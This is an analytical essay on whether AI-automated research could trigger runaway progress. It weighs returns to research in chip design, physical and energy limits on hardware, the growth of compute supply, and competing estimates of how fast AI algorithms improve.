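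I think this is the most serious weakness in using the chip record to predict a fast loop. The finding that r is well above 1 is fairly robust, but we can't tell from four decades of gradual hiring how much a sudden, large increase in researchers would help.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made a more general case against runaway progress in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay for MIT Technology Review in 2011. They argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. Their main example was the human brain, which they expected to take much longer to understand than enthusiasts hoped.

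Patents offer some support. The 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues cites Griliches (1994) on the decline in patents per dollar of research spending. It also cites Benjamin Jones (2009), who found that inventors were getting their first patent later in life and working in larger teams. He argued that people have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new.

But a patent count doesn't measure how much each invention matters. If every patent improves a technology by the same *percentage*, a constant number of patents a year produces exponential progress. According to the draft, patent statistics for most of the twentieth century are consistent with this reading. Fewer patents per dollar would still mean that each step costs more, as the chip data also show.

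In the Jones equation, the complexity brake is a β above zero. It stops the loop only if β is larger than λ. With λ = 1, the chip record gives a β of about 0.2, so the brake exists but is too weak to stop the loop. Allen and Greaves could reply that understanding intelligence is harder than shrinking transistors, and the chip data have no bearing on that. Jones's finding about inventors may also apply poorly to AI, because each new human researcher has to spend years learning what others already know, while a laboratory can train one model and copy it.

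Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commentary goes further and questions whether "harder" is the right word. By its figures, 25 doublings have made chips about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. It asks why that should surprise anyone, since each researcher now adds over a million times as much density in absolute terms as one did in the early 1970s. The complaint about the word is fair, but it doesn't affect r, which compares doublings with doublings.

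### Did researchers run out of ideas or add more products?

Not all economists accept that ideas getting harder to find explains why steady growth needed more researchers. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival family of models in which a constant research team can improve a given product at a constant percentage rate indefinitely. As the population grows, companies develop more kinds of product and spread the extra researchers across them. Total research rises but research *per product* doesn't, so the growth rate stays the same.

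Bloom and colleagues looked at individual products to rule this out and found that research effort rose for those too. Trammell doesn't think this settles the question. He credits Aghion and colleagues (2025) with pointing out that companies may replace a product once it becomes too hard to improve. Each product would then get harder to improve, while the economy as a whole kept finding new products with plenty of room for improvement.

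This could make the loop look stronger when applied to chips. Suppose the industry went from making one kind of chip to making six, and split its researchers equally among them. The 18-fold rise in total research would then be only a threefold rise for each kind. If each kind still improved at the pace of Moore's law, r would be about 14 instead of 5.

But Trammell also describes a version in which a product can improve only so fast, however many researchers work on it. Growth could still speed up, because robots could build more robots ever faster, but the acceleration might be slow. A high r would then be a very misleading guide to what a million AI chip designers could do. The objection therefore makes both faster and slower outcomes possible.

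Trammell still thinks that progress per researcher has slowed mostly because new ideas are getting harder to find. He also thinks almost all the rival models have a serious problem because they imply that society could have had spectacular growth at any time by concentrating its researchers on fewer and fewer products, which he finds implausible.

### An average over 43 years

Whichever model is right, an r of 5 describes the chips of 1971 to 2014, which were far from any physical limit for most of that time. Chips, like algorithms, have a limit, and near it the remaining room for improvement matters as much as r. Suppose only six more doublings are physically possible and r stays at 5 until the last one. If λ = 1 and AI does all the research, the loop would complete them in about four and a half years, compared with 12 at the pace of Moore's law. Chips would then be 64 times better, and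 the hardware loop would stop.

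## How much further hardware can go, and how quickly

Six doublings was only an example, and the actual number depends on what one counts. Physics limits both how fast a chip can work through a sequence of steps and how much calculation it can do per joule of energy. How soon anyone could design, build and install better chips depends mostly on factories, power stations and money.

This section covers the chain of steps first because Yudkowsky's speed-doubling series, in which researchers *think* faster after every doubling, relies on it. Chips stopped getting faster in this way about twenty years ago.

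### Why clock speeds stalled

A chip runs in time with a clock, and a gigahertz is a billion ticks a second. For decades, smaller transistors also meant faster clocks. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974.

In Dennard scaling, engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance (the charge the transistor stores per volt) also falls to 0.7. The energy needed to switch the transistor once is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49, or about 0.34. The smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, so it draws about half the power. Twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip gives off the same heat as before.

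Dennard scaling ended because the voltage couldn't keep falling. Lowering the voltage without losing speed requires lowering the threshold at which a transistor switches on. But transistors leak some current even when off, and at room temperature each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold increases that leakage about tenfold. If the voltage stays the same, shrinking the transistor reduces the energy per switch only to 0.7 of its previous value. A clock 1.4 times as fast cancels that saving, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat.

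By the mid-2000s, cooling could no longer remove enough of the heat that faster clock speeds produced. Intel sold a desktop processor that ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, runs at 1.83 gigahertz.

Better transistors have since removed much of the leakage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts if they leaked like the older flat design. With the fin-shaped transistors that chip makers adopted in the 2010s, the figure is about a hundredth of a watt. But Dennard scaling hasn't resumed. Chips run at about 0.7 volts today, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected 0.6 volts at the end of its fifteen-year horizon.

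### More work at once, but no faster thought

The H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 540,000 per clock cycle, by running them in parallel. This is as good as a faster clock for a job that splits into independent pieces, but it doesn't help when every step needs the result of the one before.

A language model generates text in this kind of chain, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the earlier ones. For a model with 70 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in one byte, a new token takes about 140 billion operations, which the H100 can do in 0.14 milliseconds. But the chip also has to fetch all the weights from memory for each token. At 3.35 trillion bytes a second, that takes 21 milliseconds, about 150 times as long. So the chip can produce at most 48 tokens a second for one user, and adding more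 multipliers wouldn't change that.

A chip can use each weight it loads from memory to serve a hundred users at once. This raises total output almost a hundredfold but doesn't make any single chain of thought faster.

Spreading the model over eight chips cuts the fetching time to 2.6 milliseconds, but the chips then have to exchange results many times per token. Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock, so a signal takes at least 600 ticks to cross a 100-metre hall. Spreading one model over more machines therefore speeds it up to a point and then slows it down.

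Chip makers have put a lot of effort into memory, and Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Counting only operations per second will therefore underestimate how many AI researchers the chips can run. Designs that keep the weights on the chip itself can also make a single model write several times faster, but this gain in serial speed can't be repeated, because a design can move the weights next to the multipliers only once.

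For the hardware loop, this means that doubling computing power mostly adds AI researchers rather than making each one think twice as fast. How much they help depends on λ, the exponent for extra researchers, which can't be determined from the chip record. The speed-doubling series, read literally, fails here, and the argument holds only in a weaker form, in which researchers grow in number instead of getting ever faster.

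### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

Hardware needs electricity, so the other physical limit is how much calculation a joule can power. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information always produces at least a certain amount of heat.

A box with a single gas molecule in it can store one bit. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 without knowing what it was. You can do this by pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half remains.

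The molecule pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). Adding up pressure times change in volume, from V down to V/2, gives the work:

W = kT ln 2

If the temperature stays constant, all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, it comes to 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, which is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^−21, which is kT without the ln 2. The slip is much too small to affect their conclusions.)

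Nvidia's B300 chip brought in most of the company's AI revenue at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia rates it at about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and up to 1,400 watts. Dividing the power by the speed gives 9 × 10^−14 joules per operation, which is 32 million times Landauer's minimum. That seems to leave room for 25 more doublings in energy efficiency.

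This estimate overstates the room for improvement, first because an operation erases more than one bit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, note that an 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least eight bits. They round this up to ten to cover the intermediate steps, which shrinks the gap to about three million.

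A bit also has to keep its value until the chip uses it. Random thermal motion can flip a bit, and in the simplest model, the chance of this happening across an energy barrier E is e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's minimum the chance is one half, so the bit would store nothing. A barrier of 40 kT lowers the chance to 4 in a billion billion, but a chip with a hundred billion transistors running at a billion cycles a second has 10^20 chances for error each second, so it would still make about 400 errors a second. At 60 kT, it would make about one error every two weeks. That barrier is 87 times Landauer's minimum, in line with the one to two orders of magnitude that Ho and colleagues allow for reliability.

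### What present chip technology has left

Real circuits have a much lower ceiling on energy efficiency than an idealized box of gas. Almost all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), a way of building logic from pairs of transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy a 4-bit operation could need on a CMOS chip by adding the energy used to switch transistors to the energy used to charge the wires between them.

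They gave each quantity a range:

| Quantity | Range | Middle, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules | 1.7 × 10^−19 joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads | 6.3 × 10^−11 farads |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

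The lowest count of switches is based on a textbook 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. In practice, only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any one clock cycle. The highest count allows for the control logic that real chips need around the multiplier.

The middle values give a result close to theirs. Charging one wire takes capacitance × length × voltage squared, or about 1.8 × 10^−19 joules, almost the same as one switch. Each operation takes three hundred of each, or roughly 10^−16 joules, so one joule would power about 9 × 10^15 operations. Ho and colleagues drew values from the ranges at random many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15. Their estimate is lower because in most draws either the wires or the switches use a lot of energy, and the larger of the two dominates the sum.

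They converted this limit to 16-bit operations, compared it with the H100, and found room for another 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. They call the study a first pass, but Davidson and colleagues used its result, rounded to 200, in 2025.

The choice of number length matters here, as it did for the returns to research. Ho and colleagues assume that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, but on the B300 it needs about a sixth. At 16 bits, the B300 is about a quarter more efficient than the H100. Its efficiency could still rise by a factor of 160 at 16 bits, or 440 at 4 bits, before reaching the limit. Comparing today's efficiency in one format with the limit in the other can overstate or understate the remaining improvement by several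 doublings.

Their limit may also be too optimistic, because it mostly counts short wires inside the calculating unit. In their table of present-day energy use, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), while fetching one bit from memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once. If chips can't reuse data much more than they do now, better transistors will save less energy than the limit suggests.

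The industry also can't count on smaller transistors to get there. The 2022 roadmap projected that the spacing between transistor gates would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. That would multiply density by about 1.6 in fifteen years, less than one doubling. Most of the remaining gain would have to come from lower voltages, shorter wires and simpler circuits around each multiplier.

### Getting past the CMOS limit

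The study covers only chips that discard the energy in a wire each time they switch it. A reversible computer would recover most of that energy. It would also keep enough information to run every step backwards, so it would erase almost nothing and Landauer's minimum would hardly apply. But its circuits would have to charge their wires gradually, and they would need about ten times as long to waste a tenth as much energy. Producing the same output would therefore take many more chips, and each chain of thought would slow down. Engineers have built small circuits that recover part of their energy, but nobody sells a reversible processor that competes with ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues describe the technique as very challenging to use in digital CMOS.

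Light can carry data without charging a wire, and data centres already use it for longer connections. Sending a bit off a chip electrically takes 1 to 10 picojoules, so optical links closer to the chip could save a lot of energy on communication, but they wouldn't make the transistors more efficient. Laboratories have also built circuits that multiply with light, though converting the results back into electrical signals cancels part of the energy saving.

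### From a factor to a number of years

A tenfold improvement takes 3.3 doublings. Calculations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years until 2000 and have doubled about every 2.7 years since. GPUs have improved at the slower rate.

| Limit | Factor left | Doublings | Years at 2.7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, one standard deviation below the central estimate | 41 | 5.4 | 14 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 207 | 7.7 | 21 |
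| CMOS, one standard deviation above | 1,000 | 10 | 27 |
| Landauer, ten bits erased per operation | 3 million | 21.5 | 58 |
| Landauer, one bit erased per operation | 32 million | 25 | 67 |

The CMOS rows start from the H100 and the Landauer rows from chips of about 2025 or 2026, so their years are counted from different dates.

Energy costs also limit how much computation a dollar can buy. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, computation would get only 11 times cheaper. If they also reached the central CMOS limit, it would get about 2,300 times cheaper at the same electricity price. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. At that rate, the 11 doublings needed to reach this limit would take 19 years.

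### How long a better chip takes to arrive

These doublings contribute to the feedback loop only once the chips are running. Designing a new AI chip usually takes two years or more, although companies can launch chips more often by working on several generations at once. Manufacturing a wafer then takes roughly three months, because it has to go through hundreds of steps in order. AI could greatly shorten the design work, but it can't easily speed up the chemical processes used in manufacturing.

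If the design needs a new manufacturing process, the factory has to be built first. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. In 2024 it estimated that three Arizona factories would cost over $65 billion, and for 2026 it planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion worldwide. Printing the finest circuit patterns also requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the newest cost well over $300 million each.

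Even when the factories exist, sales take time to build up. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 chips of the H100 line in the third quarter of 2022, when it first appeared, and about 790,000 in the peak quarter two years later. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026, though Rubin had started shipping by the time of a later update. Delivered chips can take further time to install, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*.

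Hardware progress is uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the newer Blackwell chips. Someone who measured only the second period could mistake the effect of a new chip generation for runaway progress.

Old chips do little to slow hardware progress while the total stock is growing fast. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. But if growth stopped, laboratories would have to replace old chips to benefit from better ones. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, so only a sixth to a third of the stock would be replaced each year.

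### More chips, at the pace of money and power

Laboratories can also buy more chips, and recently that has mattered more than improvements to each chip. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Its newer estimate is that capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023.

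The seven-month figure covers the whole stock of chips, and the nine-month figure only the capacity added each quarter. But if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so the slowdown is real.

Capacity sold grew 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold, so spending must have grown about 1.68-fold. Epoch AI's sales figures are roughly consistent with this, rising from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, after inflation. Measured in doublings, a bit under half of the growth in capacity came from better value and the rest from higher spending.

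The largest individual systems grew in much the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their performance had doubled every nine months, through more and better chips. More recently, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity doubles every ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt doubles about every two years. The rest of the growth comes from drawing more power.

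Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, for a time the largest on record, has computing power equivalent to 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion.

In an economy of today's size, chip budgets can keep growing at this rate for several years but not for several decades. Spending of $196 billion that rises 1.68-fold a year reaches $2.6 trillion by 2030 and $35 trillion by 2035, which is close to a third of today's annual world output. If AI made the economy much larger, it could afford more chips, but that would be another feedback loop with its own delays.

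Electricity looks like a tighter limit in the short run than in the long run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's AI chips passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. They think that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as much power for AI, or about 18 doublings.

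The amount of sunlight available doesn't show that anybody could build the solar panels quickly or would be allowed to. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years.

Memory is getting scarcer too. It accounts for nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to a May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Another analysis from the same month finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

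Computing capacity can still grow fast despite shortages like these. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* looked at supply-chain bottlenecks in 2025 and projected growth of 2.25-fold a year, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. The stock of 15 million at the start of 2026 would reach about 94 million by then if it grew 2.5-fold a year, or 163 million if it grew 3.3-fold. The forecast's assumptions about bottlenecks seem to have been about right or slightly too strict, although the two counts may define the stock differently.

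### "A bit faster"

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, rejected the idea of a runaway because computers have limits. He told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that computers can only get so big and so fast, so self-improving machines would take us to the same place and "we'd just get there a bit faster". He accepted that progress might accelerate for a while first.

He is right that hardware cannot improve without limit, and the limit he had in mind had already begun to constrain serial speed when he said this. Whether he is right about the total amount of calculation depends on how much "a bit" is.

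The Jones equation can be used to estimate how quickly hardware could improve. Energy efficiency doubled every 2.7 years while research effort across the chip industry doubled every 10.3 years, so r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research effort, is about 3.8. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency, and λ is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 0.6 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 2.7 years, the 7.7 doublings to the central estimate of the CMOS limit take 6.6 years, compared with 21 at the historical pace.

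But the seventh doubling would take only six or seven weeks, less time than a wafer spends in the factory. If no doubling can take less than a year, the total rises to ten years. If none can take less than two years, the total is 16 years, and Hawkins's phrase becomes a fair description. The result also depends on two favourable assumptions, that r stays at 3.8 up to the limit and that λ is 1. A loop that runs through chip factories is therefore unlikely to be abrupt, even if its r is well above the threshold.

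Cunningham and colleagues argue that an acceleration would be notable even if it later stopped. The central estimate leaves room for 207 times as much calculation from the same electricity. If AI's share of the power supply also grew a hundredfold, the total increase could be about 20,000-fold. Reaching that level in ten years instead of twenty would give governments and companies half as long to adapt to the same computers. The argument from limits also leaves out better algorithms, which don't require new hardware to be manufactured.

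## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms can run on existing chips, so they could drive the loop faster than hardware could. But their progress is harder to measure than a chip's speed, because an algorithm's efficiency can only be judged against an older algorithm on a particular task. Researchers who picked different tasks and starting points have found yearly efficiency gains in AI from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

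### Racing the old program against the new one

The simplest method is to run an old program and a new one on the same problems and the same computer. The hardware doesn't change, so any difference in running time comes from the software.

Katja Grace collected many such comparisons in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. She covered logic problems known as Boolean satisfiability (SAT), board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (planning and scheduling) and machine learning. Her records covered periods ranging from a few years to four decades. She judged that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. This range is the spread across fields, not a statistical interval.

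Her survey also shows how the choice of fields and test problems can mislead. In regular SAT competitions, the programs became 5% to 15% faster a year. Programs for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities have to be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year. But people had singled out mixed integer programming because it had improved so much. When researchers measured past SAT progress on problems they chose afterwards, it also appeared much faster than in the competitions.

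Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson reduced this bias in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) by searching textbooks and research papers for 113 families of algorithms, going back to the 1940s. They compared the number of steps each algorithm needs in theory rather than timing programs. About half of the families had hardly improved, while 14% had improved enormously. For problems with a million data points, 30% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware, and for a billion data points, 43% had.

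Problem size matters because a better algorithm often saves more on bigger problems. Sorting a list of n items by comparing every item with every other takes about n² steps, while a good method takes about n × log₂ n. The good method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million.

The NanoGPT speedrun competition applies the racing method to language models. Contestants start from OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's re-creation of the smallest GPT-2 model. They try to train a model of about the same size to the same loss in less time on eight H100 chips. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The training data stay the same, and every record comes with its code and timings.

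In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach put the total gain at roughly 30-fold. He used AI systems to estimate how many operations each record took, and found that nearly all of the gain since the contest began came from using fewer operations. Better use of the chips contributed a factor of only 1.1.

Gundlach counts from 2019, when GPT-2 appeared, which makes a 30-fold gain 1.6-fold a year. The contest began in 2024, and a 30-fold gain in two years would be about 5.5-fold a year. The slower figure makes more sense, because the first contestants could use five years of published ideas that weren't in a copy of GPT-2. Contestants also tune their programs to one small model, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger ones.

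### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

Another method fixes the result and looks for the training run that reaches it with the least compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 program that was much better than earlier systems at recognizing the photographs in a collection called ImageNet. They trained later programs until each matched AlexNet and counted the operations required. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown 1.7-fold a year. They gave no uncertainty interval, and the trend is based on only a handful of record-setting programs.

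By design, this method does not count progress from ideas that only help programs do things AlexNet could not do at all.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same kind of measurement for GPT-2, a 700-fold fall since 2019. Over seven years, that means efficiency grew about 2.55-fold a year (the seventh root of 700).

Estimates of algorithmic progress can easily include gains from cheaper chips. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the original GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train (32 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each), while he can now beat its score on a set of 22 tests for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in cost, or about 2.5-fold a year. But by Gundlach's estimate, a dollar bought about 11 times as much calculation in 2024 as in 2019. Without that gain, the fall is about 55-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. Gundlach's total, which excludes chip prices but includes improvements in data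 and its use, is around 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues attribute their whole 700-fold gain to algorithms. If it includes any hardware gain, the true algorithmic rate is below 2.5-fold a year.

The estimated rate also depends on how efficiently the starting model, GPT-2, was trained. GPT-2 probably went over the same text many times, which wastes compute. OpenAI never published the number of passes, and estimates range from about 10 to 100. If a competent team in 2019 could have reached the same loss with a third of the compute, only 233-fold of the 700-fold fall in compute is algorithmic progress, and the rate drops to 2.2-fold a year. If OpenAI used three times as much compute as people think, the fall is 2,100-fold and the rate is 3.0-fold a year.

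Such errors have little effect on a yearly rate estimated over seven years, but over seven months, a threefold error in the starting compute would multiply the yearly rate by almost seven. Recent estimates often rely on periods this short because AI models soon get nearly everything right on any one test.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. It used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). For each score, the analysis picks out every model that reached it with less compute than any model before, and fits a line through these records. The answer depends heavily on the score:

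| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

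The median across all the scores is 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores the author trusted most is 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

The records for a score of 45 begin with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark about a week later with far less, but this gap doesn't reflect a tenfold improvement in algorithms during that week. One reader suspected that Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, explained the whole result, so the author removed both. The average fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim.

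A missing model can distort the estimates at the low-score end of the table. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models that used less compute had surely passed the lowest of these earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 in November 2022, but it has no compute estimate. If it used a tenth of GPT-4's compute, the compute needed to score 5 would have fallen roughly 5-fold a year instead of 16-fold.

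Anson Ho gives a more extreme case in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

### Using a scaling law to separate algorithms from compute

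Few models set records, so other researchers use all the models they can find from many years. They fit the models' results with a scaling law, which is a formula for how performance improves as models get larger and train on more data. They treat any improvement that size and data can't explain as algorithmic.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) did this for ImageNet. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the study covers about a hundred programs, and better algorithms improved results as much as doubling compute every nine months would have (95% interval 4 to 25 months). That is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year (interval 1.4 to 8), compared with the 1.7-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown found on the same photographs. One likely reason for the difference is that the scaling law also includes gains well above AlexNet's accuracy.

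Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for better accuracy among its causes. They used Shapley values, which average the gain from adding each cause over all possible orders of adding them. They found that algorithms and compute contributed about equally.

Ho and other researchers extended the approach to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), with over 200 models from 2012 to 2023. The study covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In outline, the formula is:

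loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants to estimate, including E, the loss that remains however large the model gets. Better algorithms count in the formula as extra weights and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two gains multiply. If a year of new methods makes each weight and each token count for 1.7 times as much, the methods cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.7 × 1.7, or about 2.9.

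*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. That rate was comparable to those for other kinds of software, and perhaps on the faster side. Ho wrote in Epoch AI's summary that growth in compute had contributed more to progress in language models than algorithms had.

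The original interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. With updated data, Ho now gives 1.5-fold to 64-fold. One reason the range is so wide is that compute grew steadily over time. If the leading models use four times as much compute every year and their loss falls steadily, a formula in which compute explains the fall can fit as well as one in which algorithms do. Only exceptions, such as a small new model or a large old one, help distinguish the two explanations.

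The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR (an organization that tests what AI models can do), pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction. According to Ho's account of the criticism, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his study found.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill and two colleagues estimated that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. They used METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and only experiment compute improves algorithms. That assumption rules out a software-only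 runaway from the start, so their result can't be evidence against one.

### Inferring efficiency from a capability index

A benchmark can't measure progress among models that all fail it or all pass it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on their method. The ECI also gives each model a single capability score, but in different units.

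Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is an S-shaped function of C − D. The score is 50% when C equals D, and it approaches 100% as C rises above D and 0% as C falls below it. Two models that have not been run on the same benchmark can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

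To get from capability to efficiency, they write

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Llama models. Each family used one training method at four model sizes.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly its historical pace, and k = 0.168, then compute adds 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25 units of capability a year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so the remaining 0.30 came from better algorithms. Getting that 0.30 from compute alone would take e^(0.30/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so algorithmic efficiency grows about 6-fold a year. This matches the paper's central estimate.

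The result is very sensitive to k. For the Llama 3.1 family, k is only 0.12, which raises the estimate in two ways. Compute accounts for 0.18 units, leaving 0.37 for algorithms, and each unit requires more compute, so the yearly gain becomes e^(0.37/0.12), or about 22-fold. The paper's own figures are 20-fold with Llama 3.1 (95% interval 7 to 50) and 4-fold with Llama 2 (1 to 10). Ho, Denain and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

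### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Smallest GPT-2, fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | not given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, to 2022 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
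| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2–40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability index | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho, in 2026 | All training, a personal best guess | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%) |

(The ranges are 95% intervals unless marked otherwise. MIRI's range belongs to its author's overall guess of 20-fold, not to the measured 16 to 60.)

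The language-model estimates that come with a range probably measure different gains, because they cover different years, stages of training and kinds of progress, although all their ranges include a 5-fold gain. The low figures also tend to come from small training runs, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain appears only at high training compute.

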